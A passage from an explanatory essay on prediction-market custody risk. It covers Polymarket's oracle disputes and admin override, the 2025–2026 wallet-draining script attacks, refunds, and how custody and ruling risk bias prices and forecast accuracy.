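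Dishonest voters would lose their tokens only if someone appeals the false result in time and the second-tier reviewer judges the appeal correctly. The proof assumes that both always happen. The system therefore still relies on a trusted reviewer, and a corrupt one could confiscate honest voters' tokens or approve a false result. The reviewer has less power than Kalshi because it hears only appeals and cannot redirect the payout. But markets too large for the voters' stake to secure would go straight to the reviewer, and those are the most profitable to corrupt.

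Liu and colleagues limit the guarantee to questions with a definite answer, which they say excludes the Zelensky and Strategy markets. It would be unreasonable to punish a voter for misjudging whether Zelensky's outfit was a suit. For those markets they recommend better wording, clear cut-off times and prompt clarifications, which are sensible but harder to achieve than they sound. Of the three disputes above, the design would have helped only with the one about Ukraine.

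### Polymarket's own override

Polymarket's contracts let administrators get round a UMA vote, although The Defiant wrote that the company can't override one. In practice, Polymarket has tended to let votes stand. Substreams, a service for reading blockchain data, lists the events that the adapter between UMA and Conditional Tokens can record, including when a question is flagged, paused, reset or resolved in an emergency. An administrator flags the question, waits out a delay and then enters the payouts directly. This has to happen before the adapter passes on UMA's answer, because Conditional Tokens accepts only one report. For the newer contracts, OpenZeppelin refers to a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator who can enter a result if a question gets stuck.

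An oracle needs an emergency power like this for questions that UMA can never answer. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* warns that the power may be too weak for linked markets, where vague guidelines for writing questions can produce cases that it doesn't fix.

An administrator could use the same power to resolve the mayoral market in favor of the losing candidate. Polymarket's traders therefore depend on the company's honesty at resolution, much as Kalshi's traders do, but Kalshi openly makes the decision and answers to a regulator for it.

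Polymarket probably avoids using the override because it benefits from not being the judge. Chepkova points out that sending disputes to outside token holders strengthened Polymarket's claim to be a decentralised system beyond the CFTC's reach. In June 2024, a vote on whether Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT went in favour of people who had bet that he wasn't. DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token* describes the company's objections to the result. Polymarket let the vote stand and refunded traders who had lost.

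### How close this comes to embezzlement

Ana loses her $50 whether someone wires it to a private account or falsely declares that the mayor lost. If a Kalshi employee ruled falsely so that a friend's shares would pay, most people would call it theft, and a prosecutor could easily find a charge. If the allegation is right, the voter in the Ukraine case did much the same, but with power that came from holding tokens rather than from a job.

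But a false ruling can divert only one market's collateral, not every deposit, and the cheat gets only the share paid on his own tokens. If he holds a tenth of the tokens on the side that should have lost, nine tenths of the diverted money goes to other holders. The victims still lose as much as if he had taken it all.

A false resolution is also hard to hide. Peregrine's founder forged bank statements for about 20 years, but a false resolution is public within minutes, and everyone who lost money knows it. This gives traders a chance to leave and Polymarket a strong reason to prevent another, though it did not help those who were in the Ukraine market.

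Many wrong rulings involve no dishonesty. The suit market had two defensible answers, and some of its voters surely believed the one they chose. Embezzlement requires intent, as the Tokyo court's treatment of Mark Karpelès showed, and a bad reading of a vague rule is closer to a referee's mistake. I'd put the Ukraine ruling near embezzlement and the suit ruling near a referee's mistake.

The Strategy ruling fits neither description well. Nobody has shown that Polymarket's staff profited from the clarification, but after people had staked their money, the staff changed, or at best completed, the rule that decided who got it. An operator that can do this has some custody of the money, and so does an administrator with an override.

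A Polymarket trader cheated by a wrong resolution is in one respect worse off than an embezzler's victims. Customers of MF Global and Peregrine had claims against a bankrupt firm, and a trustee spent years collecting for them. On Polymarket, the contract still pays out every dollar it owes, so it leaves no shortfall to recover. Ana's tokens are worth nothing under the code. Any claim she has is against the people who decided the outcome, and she would first have to identify them and persuade a court that they owed her an honest answer.

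## Stolen accounts and compromised websites

A thief can take Ana's 50 tokens without corrupting an oracle by getting her wallet to send them to him. Thieves attack a custodial exchange because the money is in its accounts. On Polymarket, money moves when a trader's wallet signs, so they attack the trader's key, the service that stores it, and the web page where she signs. Between December 2025 and October 2026, thieves broke into customers' accounts at least three times and once obtained a key belonging to the company.

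### How a drainer works

Polymarket's page is a program that runs in Ana's browser. When she places an order, the page writes a message and passes it to her wallet to sign. Like most sites, the page also loads scripts from other companies, for example to measure its loading speed. The browser gives those scripts nearly the same powers as the site's own code. A drainer is a script that uses these powers to empty wallets.

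cside's *Inside the Polymarket $3M client-side supply-chain attack* (2026) reconstructs the kind that struck in June 2026:

1. The attacker breaks into an outside company and changes a script that Polymarket already loads.
2. Ana opens the real Polymarket site and connects her wallet.
3. The script sends her wallet a request to let the attacker's address move her pUSD.
4. Ana expects a routine request at this point, so she signs.
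5. The pUSD contract checks the signature, finds that it is genuine and records the permission.
6. The attacker moves her whole balance to his own address.

Every contract involved does what its code specifies. The signature proves that Ana's key signed the message, but the contract cannot detect that she misunderstood it. The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help, because the address is right. A hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key and asks its owner to confirm each signature, gives her one more chance to notice the problem if its screen describes the request in words she understands.

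Some customers never see a wallet's confirmation screen. They sign in with an email address or a Google account, and a login provider manages the key. This is much easier for beginners, but anyone who takes over the login can use the key.

### Four thefts in eleven months

| Date | What the thief controlled | Stolen | Who lost it | What Polymarket did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Accounts, through a login provider | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Promised to contact the victims |
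| 22 May 2026 | A company key | About $700,000 | Polymarket | Replaced the key |
| 25 June 2026 | An outside company's script | About $3 million | Fewer than 15 accounts | Promised full refunds |
| 29 October 2026 | Another outside company's script | About $2.7 million | About 726 wallets | Halted trading, returned $3.9 million |

Polymarket's customers had lost money to similar attacks before. Crypto News Navigator reports that in September 2024, people who signed in through Google said someone had sent their USDC to phishing addresses. Later, scammers took more than $500,000 by posting links to fake login pages in the site's comment sections.

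The December breach is the hardest to assess because Polymarket disclosed neither the sum lost nor the number of victims. The blockchain doesn't show either figure, because a theft with a valid signature looks the same there as a customer moving her own money. Several customers reported missing funds and suspicious login attempts, and Polymarket blamed an outside login provider that it didn't name. According to cryptonewz (2025), some customers guessed that it was Magic Labs, whose software creates wallets for people who sign in by email.

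In May a thief took Polymarket's own money. Protos' *Polymarket exploited for $700K in private key hack* relays a report from the blockchain analysts Bubblemaps that he was removing 5,000 POL, about $460, every 30 seconds. The first public alerts described a compromised admin address, and CryptoSlate's *Polymarket suffers live POL drain as team rules out feared contract exploit* notes that this alarm spread faster than the explanation. A Polymarket developer said the key was six years old and part of an internal system for topping up a wallet, Live Bitcoin News reports. The regular withdrawals suggest the thief was collecting each refill as it arrived, much as the thief at Mt. Gox had done with copied keys.

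Customers lost nothing in the May theft, but it is evidence of a risk to their money, because the company that left a six-year-old key in a working system also relies on its own keys to protect the vault behind pUSD. After the theft, it moved its private keys into a key management service, which signs on request without revealing the key.

The June theft was about as large as the one in October but hit far fewer people. An investigator known as Specter traced $2.94 million to at least 11 wallets, and Bubblemaps put the number of accounts below 15, so the average victim lost at least $200,000. Polymarket said the script ran only "for some users". Together with the size of the losses, this suggests the attacker targeted rich accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers stole three million dollars from Polymarket users* (2026) reports that the attacker quickly moved the money to Ethereum and converted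 it to about 1,893 ether. Unlike USDC, which backs pUSD, ether has no issuer that could freeze it.

Traders who avoid the website can also be attacked through software they install. In July somebody published a fake Polymarket toolkit for programmers, one of 25 similar packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-10033* (2026) records that the toolkit began searching the computer for private keys and wallet files as soon as anyone installed it.

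### 29 October 2026

The script in October came from DebugBear, a British company that measures how fast websites load. According to *Polymarket Returns $3.9 Million to Traders as DebugBear Cites DNS Hijack* (Kovacs, 2026), DebugBear said that attackers had gained access to its domain records through its registrar, the firm that registers its web address. These records direct browsers to the right server. After the attackers changed them, browsers that requested DebugBear's script for Polymarket's page received the attackers' file instead. Early findings suggest that the attackers targeted only one of DebugBear's customers.

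This drainer seems to have needed less from its victims than the one in June. It used people's logged-in sessions to sell their positions and move the money out, according to Polymarket's status page, cited in *Third Party Scripts* (David, 2026). Victims may only have had to open the site.

Polymarket's outage began at 2 p.m. Eastern time. The company paused the relayer and let traders cancel orders but not place them. The halt lasted about an hour, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, *Polymarket halts trading following third-party security incident*, 2026). Wired reported several hours, which may include the investigation. Polymarket US, the company's custodial exchange, kept running normally.

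Estimates of the theft range from $2.1 million to $2.7 million, and they mostly fit together:

- The lowest comes from Greig (2026), in *Polymarket confirms cyberattack on third-party provider after outages*. Several security companies had followed losses to one address that had received more than $2.1 million, so this was a minimum from the first day.
- Helme (2026), in *Polymarket's CSP Allowed Every Part of the $2.6 Million Crypto Theft*, rebuilt the timeline from blockchain records. He found that the script had run for about 50 minutes and taken 28.6 million POL, worth about $2.6 million.
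- Bubblemaps counted about $2.7 million from around 700 users, according to the Wired report in Slashdot's *Polymarket Halted International Trading After Hackers Drained Accounts* (2026).

Helme's figure and the one from Bubblemaps differ by less than 4 percent, which a small difference in the price of POL would explain. The number of known victims rose from 710 wallets in Ahmed's *Polymarket Users Lose $2.7 Million in Third-Party Script Hack* (2026) to 726 in The Hacker News' *Hackers Steal About $2.7 Million From Polymarket Traders via Hijacked DebugBear Script* (2026). The average loss was about $3,700. But one trader reported losing $800,000, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Halts Trading and Pauses Relayer Amid Incident* (2026). If that is right, the others lost about $2,600 each on average.

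The $3.9 million that Polymarket returned is well above any estimate of what the thief received. The most likely reason is that the script sold people's positions quickly. Suppose Ana held 50,000 Yes tokens at 62 cents, worth $31,000, and the script sold them all at once for an average of 45 cents. The thief would get $22,500, and the buyers would pay $8,500 less than the tokens had been worth. Ana would lose the full $31,000. If the mayor then won, she could argue that she had lost $50,000.

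### Who controls the page

For 50 minutes in October, the attacker in effect controlled the money of any customer whose account the script could reach. Polymarket writes the page, so it presumably always has the same power over people who sign in the same way. A dishonest employee who could change the site's code could do the same. The company would have trouble hiding this, since every theft would appear on a public ledger and the victims would notice within hours. It also couldn't reach tokens whose owners stayed away from the site. But this is an exception to the claim that the operator can't withdraw traders' funds, and it doesn't depend on any flaw in the contracts.

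Polymarket's content security policy, which tells the browser where the page may load code from and send data to, didn't stop the October attack. Helme found that it permitted everything the attacker did. cside explains that such a policy checks where a script comes from, not how it behaves, so it can't help if a permitted source starts serving malicious code. A stricter method is to publish the expected hash of each outside script, so that the browser refuses any file that has changed. That would have blocked the attacker's file, but it also blocks a supplier's legitimate updates until the site publishes a new hash. cside and Helme's company both sell tools for this problem, but their explanation of the attack holds whether or not a site buys one. David recommends loading fewer outside scripts, which is free. Polymarket's page probably didn't need an outside script to time its loading.

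Polymarket restricted its relayer to approved contracts 13 days after the theft, apparently in response. This should stop a script from sending a customer's coins straight to a stranger, but it may not stop a script from placing bad trades. An attacker could offer Ana's Yes tokens for sale at one cent and have an accomplice ready to buy them. That would be slower and riskier than a direct transfer, since other traders might buy the tokens first, and Polymarket would see which accounts kept profiting.

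Ana can lower her risk without waiting for the company. She could buy her tokens on the site, send them to a second wallet that she never connects to any website, and redeem them from there after the election. This is less convenient, and she must not lose the second wallet's key, because no support desk can replace it.

### Refunds

Polymarket promised full refunds in June and October. In December 2025 it said it would contact the victims but gave no details about compensation. The contracts contain no rule for repaying people whose wallets signed something they shouldn't have, so the company decided whether to give each refund. It could afford them, having paid $112 million for an exchange the year before, and it had good reason to pay because it wants new customers to believe their money is safe. A small market, or one whose owners had run out of money, might make the same promise and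 be unable to keep it.

A victim whose operator did not reimburse her could try to recover her money from the thief, DebugBear or the operator. She would have to find the thief first. DebugBear had no contract with Polymarket's traders, and English courts are generally reluctant to make someone compensate a stranger for a purely financial loss, even after careless security. A claim against the operator would depend on the terms she had accepted and on whether a court thought the operator had a duty to keep its page safe for her. If the operator were bankrupt, she would probably join the ordinary creditors, and the trustee could dispute her claim. MF Global's customers were in a stronger position because the law put them ahead of most creditors and nobody doubted that the firm owed them their balances.

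And in a market like Augur, which no company runs, there might be nobody to sue at all.

Thieves can also break into custodial accounts. Someone who learned Ana's Kalshi password could make ruinous trades in her name or try to withdraw her balance. But the exchange can delay a suspicious withdrawal and correct its own ledger, whereas a transfer on Polygon is final within seconds. US law also generally limits a bank customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two business days, and a trader's own wallet has no comparable protection.

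### Flaws in the contracts

None of the four thefts relied on a flaw in Polymarket's contracts. cside and Live Bitcoin News both say so about the thefts they cover. Prediction market contracts have still cost traders money, mainly through designs that worked as written but had bad consequences. The main examples are Augur's defective questions and the cancelled bets on Polymarket. Traders escaped at least $61 million in losses by cancelling bets, about ten times what the two script attacks took, although that figure doesn't measure what honest traders lost.

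Other kinds of blockchain contract have lost much more through coding mistakes. In May 2025 an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, a blockchain exchange, because a check for oversized numbers was wrong. That November another attacker exploited rounding errors to take more than $110 million from Balancer, which holds pools of tokens. Balancer is the more worrying comparison for Conditional Tokens because its code had been public for years and had passed repeated audits. Conditional Tokens does much simpler arithmetic, which leaves fewer places for such an error.

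Most thefts are smaller. DefiLlama, a data site quoted by cside, counted about $74.9 million lost in 29 incidents in June 2026. That averages about $2.6 million per incident, close to what the October script took, though not all of the incidents involved flawed contracts.

### A few accounts or every customer

About two hours after Polymarket's outage started on 29 October, an attacker began emptying the hot wallets of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, which holds its customers' coins. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that analysts at TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion across ten blockchains. That is more than 2,000 times what the script took from Polymarket's traders that afternoon.

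The issuers of two stablecoins limited the damage. White (2026) reports in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* that by that evening Tether had frozen at least $1.567 billion of the $1.768 billion stolen in its coin, and Circle about $800 million of $823 million. White estimated that the attacker still controlled between $1.5 billion and $3 billion, more than the roughly $1.3 billion in Binance's insurance fund. Freezing the coins saved Binance's customers or owners more than $2 billion, but the same power could one day trap Ana's winnings.

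Binance promised to cover the loss and reopened withdrawals in phases from 1 November. Customers took out $3.6 billion, and investigators blamed a group linked to North Korea, according to The Irish Times' *Binance users pull $3.6bn as crypto exchange restarts services after heist* (2026). The freeze ended on 27 November, according to Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026). So Binance's customers seem to have lost access for up to four weeks but kept their money. The thief took about 4.4 percent of the exchange's total holdings if they were worth $144 billion, the figure given in a post on X that White reproduces.

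The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 through the same trick that caught Polymarket's traders. Attackers changed the code of a website that Bybit used to manage a multisig wallet. Bybit's staff saw an ordinary transfer on their screens but signed a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Custodial exchanges are therefore also vulnerable to tampered websites. Fewer people sign their transactions, presumably with more care, but each signature can move far more money. Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to replace the loss within days, and kept withdrawals open.

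Separate wallets and a common pool spread a loss differently. Suppose 1,000 customers have $1,000 each and a thief steals $5,000. If he drains five wallets, five people lose everything. If he takes it from a pool, the exchange will probably cover the loss from its own profits, and even if it can't, each customer loses only $5. Most people should therefore prefer the pool for small thefts. Separate wallets are better when the thief can take $600,000, because he has to reach 600 people before anyone stops him. With a pool he might need only one key, and the loss would probably exceed what the exchange could cover, leaving every customer waiting for a trustee.

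Losses from the website attack grow with the number of people who visit while it runs. In October the thief collected about $54,000 a minute. If Polymarket had noticed after five hours instead of 50 minutes, and customers had kept arriving at the same rate, he would have taken around $16 million.

### How much the record can support

The June and October thefts totaled $5.7 million, or 1.1 percent of the roughly $499 million in Polymarket's vault at the start of October. That percentage leaves out the stakes held in Conditional Tokens, which would lower it, and the undisclosed December losses, which would raise it. The October victims were a little under 1 percent of the roughly 84,800 addresses that held pUSD. Intrade's $700,000 shortfall was at least 12 percent of what it owed its members, but it was no larger than the May loss that Polymarket absorbed.

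Two script attacks are far too few to show that holding one's own money costs 1 percent a year. If such attacks happen at random, two in a year are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every four years to seven a year. The rate may also be different now, because Polymarket has changed its wallets and relayer since June and attackers have learned what works.

The clean record of Conditional Tokens is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Polymarket has used the contract since 2020, and nobody has drained it. But even with a 39 percent chance of a drain each year, a contract would survive six years about one time in 20, so the record alone rules out only very high risks. The contract also held less money in its early years, so thieves had less reason to try. The proof that its pool covers every payout is a better reason to trust it.

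A clean record at a custodial exchange is even weaker evidence of safety, since Peregrine had one for about 20 years before its fraud was discovered. The same calculation for the position contracts that Polymarket introduced in 2026 would rule out almost nothing, because it would cover only half a year.

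## What custody does to the forecast

The last premise in the case for smart contracts is that traders will use these markets and that the prices will forecast at least as well as those on exchanges whose operators hold the money. Custody can change a price only by changing who trades and how much they will pay, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large that effect can be.

### Errors that newcomers leave alone

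Suppose Dan has no account yet and thinks the mayor has a 60 percent chance of winning. He also sees a 5 percent chance that the exchange will lose his deposit, whoever wins the election. A Yes share pays him a dollar only if the mayor wins and the exchange can still pay, so on average it returns 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 cents. A No share returns 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 cents, so he would buy No only if Yes cost more than 62 cents. If Yes trades at 58 cents, Dan buys neither share, even though he thinks the mayor's chance of winning is higher than 58 percent.

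If an event has probability *q* and the deposit has probability *d* of being lost, a newcomer buys Yes only when it costs less than *q*(1 − *d*) and No only when Yes costs more than *q* + *d*(1 − *q*). These two prices are *d* apart, and newcomers won't correct an error between them. If customers would get part of their money back, *d* is the probability of failure times the fraction they would lose. For example, *d* is 5 percent if the exchange has a 10 percent chance of failing and would repay half.

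For an event with a 95 percent chance, the band runs from 90.3 to 95.3 cents, almost entirely below the true chance. For one with a 5 percent chance, it runs from 4.8 to 9.8 cents, almost entirely above it. Favourites can therefore stay underpriced and long shots overpriced, which makes the outcome look less certain than it is.

Custody risk also discourages new stakes. If Ana and Ben are both newcomers, their offers add up to the dollar needed for a trade only if her estimate of the mayor's chance exceeds his by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 5.3 percentage points here.

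The calculation is different for money already on the exchange. If Ana has left $500 there and doesn't plan to withdraw it, she runs the 5 percent risk whether she bets or not. A balance of *p* dollars is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to her, and the Yes share she could buy with it is worth *q*(1 − *d*). The factor (1 − *d*) cancels, so she buys whenever *p* is below *q*. So an exchange that holds enough money can price events well while it is insolvent. But Ana can correct errors only as far as her balance allows, and if she is thinking of withdrawing it, she faces the same choice as Dan.

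A 5 percent risk over a few weeks would be far too high an estimate for a supervised exchange. For the early bitcoin exchanges, several of which closed without repaying customers, a few percent a year was a reasonable guess. Even 5 percent a year is only 0.4 percent a month, which gives a band of less than half a cent. At Polymarket's 4 percent rate, the fee on a 62-cent share is about twice that. The risk *d* isn't zero in a non-custodial market either. In 2026, thieves took roughly 1 percent of customers' money through Polymarket's own web page.

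### Wrong rulings and idle money

A trader who worries about the ruling has a different problem. If the oracle reports the wrong outcome with probability *m*, a Yes share pays when the mayor wins and the ruling is right, and also when the mayor loses and the ruling is wrong. Its fair price is

*q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*m*, which equals *q* + *m*(1 − 2*q*).

If an event has a 95 percent chance and the risk of a wrong ruling is 2 percent, the price is 0.931 + 0.001, or 93.2 cents. The risk of a wrong ruling moves every price towards 50 cents, and it moves the prices of the most certain events furthest. A 50-50 resolution would have the same effect if it were twice as likely as the wrong ruling.

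This risk changes the price itself, because a wrong ruling hurts Ana and Dan alike. A reader who sees a price *p* and knows *m* can calculate (*p* − *m*)/(1 − 2*m*) and recover the 95 percent, but in practice nobody knows *m*, and it varies enormously between questions. It is probably far below 2 percent for a question about a football score and far above 2 percent for one about whether a jacket counts as a suit. A market that replaces rulings by a company's staff with a token vote may lower *d* and raise *m*, so its forecasts could get worse even though its deposits are safer.

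Full collateral has another cost under both designs. If Dan could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a dollar he receives in a year is worth 96.2 cents to him today. He discounts both shares by that factor, so he doesn't trade when the price falls within a band 3.8 cents wide, just as if he faced a 3.8 percent risk of losing his deposit.

| Chance of the event | Band with a 5% risk to the deposit | Price with a 2% risk of a wrong ruling | Band after a year without 4% interest |
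|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 to 9.8 cents | 6.8 cents | 4.8 to 8.7 cents |
| 60% | 57.0 to 62.0 cents | 59.6 cents | 57.7 to 61.5 cents |
| 95% | 90.3 to 95.3 cents | 93.2 cents | 91.3 to 95.2 cents |

With both the 5 percent risk and the lost interest, the band would be 8.7 cents wide. Exchanges can narrow it by paying interest on positions, as Polymarket does in some markets and Kalshi began doing in 2024. In a market that ends next week, the lost interest is less than a tenth of a cent.

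All three effects make prices too moderate, and political prices are in fact too moderate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compares prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges up to the end of 2025. It fits a slope that measures how much more extreme the odds implied by prices must be to match how often the events happened, where 1 means no adjustment is needed. Political contracts on Kalshi with between two days and a month to run had a slope of 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83 percent. On Polymarket the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for sports.

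Custody and bad rulings can't explain much of this compression. For a contract with an 83 percent chance of paying out to trade at 70 cents, traders would have to expect Kalshi to rule wrongly about 20 percent of the time. Fear of losing deposits could produce that price only if newcomers saw a 16 percent chance of losing their money in the week or so the contract had left. The compression also occurs under both kinds of custody, and sports contracts on the same exchanges show little of it except long before the event. Most of it must come from something about political betting or the people who do it.

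### Prices at Mt. Gox and Intrade

Custody risk visibly affected prices on Mt. Gox before the exchange collapsed. In mid-2013 US authorities seized money from accounts linked to it, and customers then had to wait weeks or months to withdraw dollars, though they could still withdraw bitcoins. For much of the second half of that year, a bitcoin cost around 10 percent more on Mt. Gox than elsewhere, because customers with dollars stuck there would pay extra for an asset they could withdraw.

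Both sides of a Mt. Gox trade were promises by the exchange, a bitcoin balance against a dollar balance. If traders expected to recover a fraction *B* of a bitcoin balance and a fraction *C* of a dollar balance, then roughly

price on Mt. Gox = price elsewhere × *B*/*C*.

With *B* at 1 and *C* at 0.9, the price is 11 percent too high. Arbitrageurs would normally have deposited coins and sold them until the gap closed, but they couldn't withdraw the dollars. An automated account called Willy was also buying bitcoins on Mt. Gox in 2013 and may have added to the premium.

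On 7 February 2014 Mt. Gox stopped bitcoin withdrawals as well, and the premium became a large discount. Around 20 February a coin there sometimes sold for less than $150, while the price was more than $500 on exchanges that still allowed withdrawals. The Mt. Gox price was too low by a factor of three or four as a measure of bitcoin's value, but it was a fairly good indicator of the exchange's solvency.

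On a prediction exchange, the stake and the payout are usually the same kind of promise. Intrade members paid and won in Intrade dollars, so *B* and *C* were equal and any doubts about the company cancelled out. Yes and No could keep adding up to a dollar until the day Intrade closed. Prices therefore probably would not have revealed the shortfall, even if some members had suspected it. Their suspicion would have shown in deposits and withdrawals, which only the company could see.

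In the weeks before the 2012 election, Intrade's prices gave Barack Obama a chance of winning several points lower than those on Betfair, a British betting exchange. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, cite a study in which David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that Intrade's prices leaned towards the traders with the most money, who were not always the best informed. One trader had placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks. Outsiders could have profited by betting against him. Fear for their deposits may have held some back, but practical obstacles were probably more important, since Betfair didn't accept Americans and card companies made it hard for Americans to fund an Intrade account.

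### Accuracy in the 2024 election

*Prediction Markets?*, by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, compared more than 2,500 political markets on Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. PredictIt and the Iowa exchange are small academic venues that limit how much each person can stake. The paper found that 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent of Kalshi's and 67 percent of Polymarket's.

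Polymarket, the only non-custodial venue of the four, was less accurate than PredictIt and Kalshi. But it also listed many more unusual questions, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate markets on every venue. After allowing for the type of question, the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket was no longer statistically significant, though PredictIt kept its lead, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). The measure is also crude, since it counts a price of 51 cents and one of 99 cents equally if the event happens.

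Crane and Strumpf used a finer measure, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and a constant forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. They scored each forecaster on every day from 7 October to 5 November 2024 that Kalshi traded the race, and averaged the scores.

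| Contests in 2024 | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| President, nationwide | 0.166 | 0.185 |
| President, seven battleground states | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| President, all 56 state and district contests | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 9 governors' races | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| 16 House districts that both listed | 0.229 | 0.223 |

Polymarket has a clear lead in the first two rows, but those rows cover what was nearly a single event. Its price for Donald Trump averaged 59.5 percent over the month, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Trump won nationally and in all seven battleground states, so the exchange with the highest price for him got the best score. If Kamala Harris had won, Polymarket's average price would have scored worse than Kalshi's, at about 0.35 to 0.33. The thirty daily scores all measure the same election, so they aren't thirty independent tests. In the other rows,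 where the races were more varied, neither exchange has a consistent advantage.

The custodial exchanges also differed more from one another than Kalshi did from Polymarket. In the national race, Betfair scored 0.176 and PredictIt a weaker 0.219. Crane and Strumpf attribute PredictIt's result to its $850 limit on each trader's stake in a contract, which kept well-informed traders from betting enough to move the price. If they are right, the limit hurt accuracy more than whatever caused the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket. PredictIt did best in one of the two studies and worst of the markets in the other because the studies scored different questions in different ways.

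In 2024, Polymarket and Kalshi differed in many ways besides custody. Kalshi began listing election contracts only on 4 October and served Americans, while Polymarket officially excluded them. Crane and Strumpf found that 86 percent of Kalshi's election traders were men and half were under 30, but they had no comparable data for Polymarket. The two exchanges also used different rules and judges. With only one large non-custodial market to study, researchers can't separate the effect of its custody from the effects of its other features.

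*Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) similarly argues that the raw timings of how fast the two exchanges finalise results don't justify naming a winner, and that a fair comparison would need the same events, contracts with the same payoff and overlapping dates.

Accuracy over a month can also hide which exchange moved first. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) used a method from stock-market research to estimate how much of the movement in the price shared by nine venues in 2024 started at each one. Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85 percent. Polymarket is non-custodial and Betfair is custodial, so custody didn't decide which venues led.

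### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 election had hundreds of races, but most published comparisons are between the markets and other forecasters. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that the markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign and beat them only near election day, when the polls were out of date. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, describes the same analysis similarly. He runs FiftyPlusOne, so he has an interest in the result, but he concedes that the markets beat his model on individual races in the last days.

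Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people with strong records, scored forecasts for 16 Senate races as they stood the day before the vote. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a better Brier score for its forecasters, 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. Those scores assume one result in Alaska, which was still undecided, and the other result would have made them 0.108 and 0.130. The clearest difference was in Iowa, where the forecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52 percent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 percent. With 16 races on a single day, a few different results could have reversed the order.

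Kalshi and Polymarket each announced that the favourite had won in 98 percent of their races. The matching figures are weak evidence that the two designs are equally good, because most of the races were foregone conclusions. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) cites an analysis by the Reason Foundation, another think tank, that split Kalshi's races by whether anyone had polled them. Favourites won 99 percent of the 344 races without polls and 89 percent of the 210 with them.

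The theft from Polymarket's customers on 29 October, five days before the vote, may offer a cleaner test of custody than a comparison of average accuracy. Kalshi was trading many of the same races, and the opinions, rules and customers on each exchange would have been nearly the same on 28 October as on 30 October. If fear for deposits affects prices, the gap between the two exchanges' prices should have widened after the theft, most of all in races with few traders, and then shrunk as Polymarket paid refunds. The refunds would have eased some of the fear, so even a real effect might be too small to detect.

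### Different prices for the same event

If traders could move freely between exchanges, two contracts on the same event would cost nearly the same. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for matching questions among more than 100,000 events on ten venues from 2018 to August 2025. About 6 percent of events had a counterpart on another venue. Even among the busiest matches, prices typically stayed 2 to 4 percent away from the level that fees and other trading costs would justify. For the 2024 presidential race, the price gap between Polymarket and Kalshi averaged about three cents before election night and reached seven.

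Suppose a trader buys Yes on Kalshi for 57 cents and No on Polymarket for 40.5 cents. One of them should pay a dollar, for a profit of 2.5 cents. For every 100 pairs, she has to keep a total of $97.50 across the two exchanges, because neither accepts the other's contract as collateral. If she thinks there is more than a 2.5 percent chance that the exchange holding her winning share won't pay, the trade isn't worth making. Custody risk can therefore keep a price gap open, and so can any risk in Polymarket's smart contracts.

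The two contracts weren't quite the same either. Gebele and Matthes note that Polymarket's would resolve when the main news networks called the race and Kalshi's when the new president took office. If the networks had called it for Trump and he had then died before the inauguration, the trader would have lost both bets. Trump was 78, and a man of that age has about a 1 percent chance of dying within eleven weeks, so the difference was worth perhaps 0.6 cents, about a quarter of the average gap.

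The rest has several plausible causes. Few people could legally use both exchanges. A French trader had built up more than $30 million of bets on Trump on Polymarket, and Crane and Strumpf don't try to estimate how much that moved the price. Clinton and Huang found that opportunities of this kind became more common in the last two weeks, when more money and attention should have removed them. Gebele and Matthes mainly blame the locked-up money and the lack of a shared definition of an event. For example, Kalshi settles its market on New York's highest temperature using a station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport.

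Price gaps of three cents between venues are about as large as the effect custody could have on a long-running market at a risky exchange, so a forecaster who relies on any single venue's price to the nearest cent trusts it too much. An average of several venues would probably be safer.

### Trades that inflate the volume

Traders use both kinds of market. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections and roughly $3 billion already on those of 2028. But volume is a poor measure of how many people's trades a price reflects, because some traders trade with themselves, which is called wash trading and is illegal in the US.

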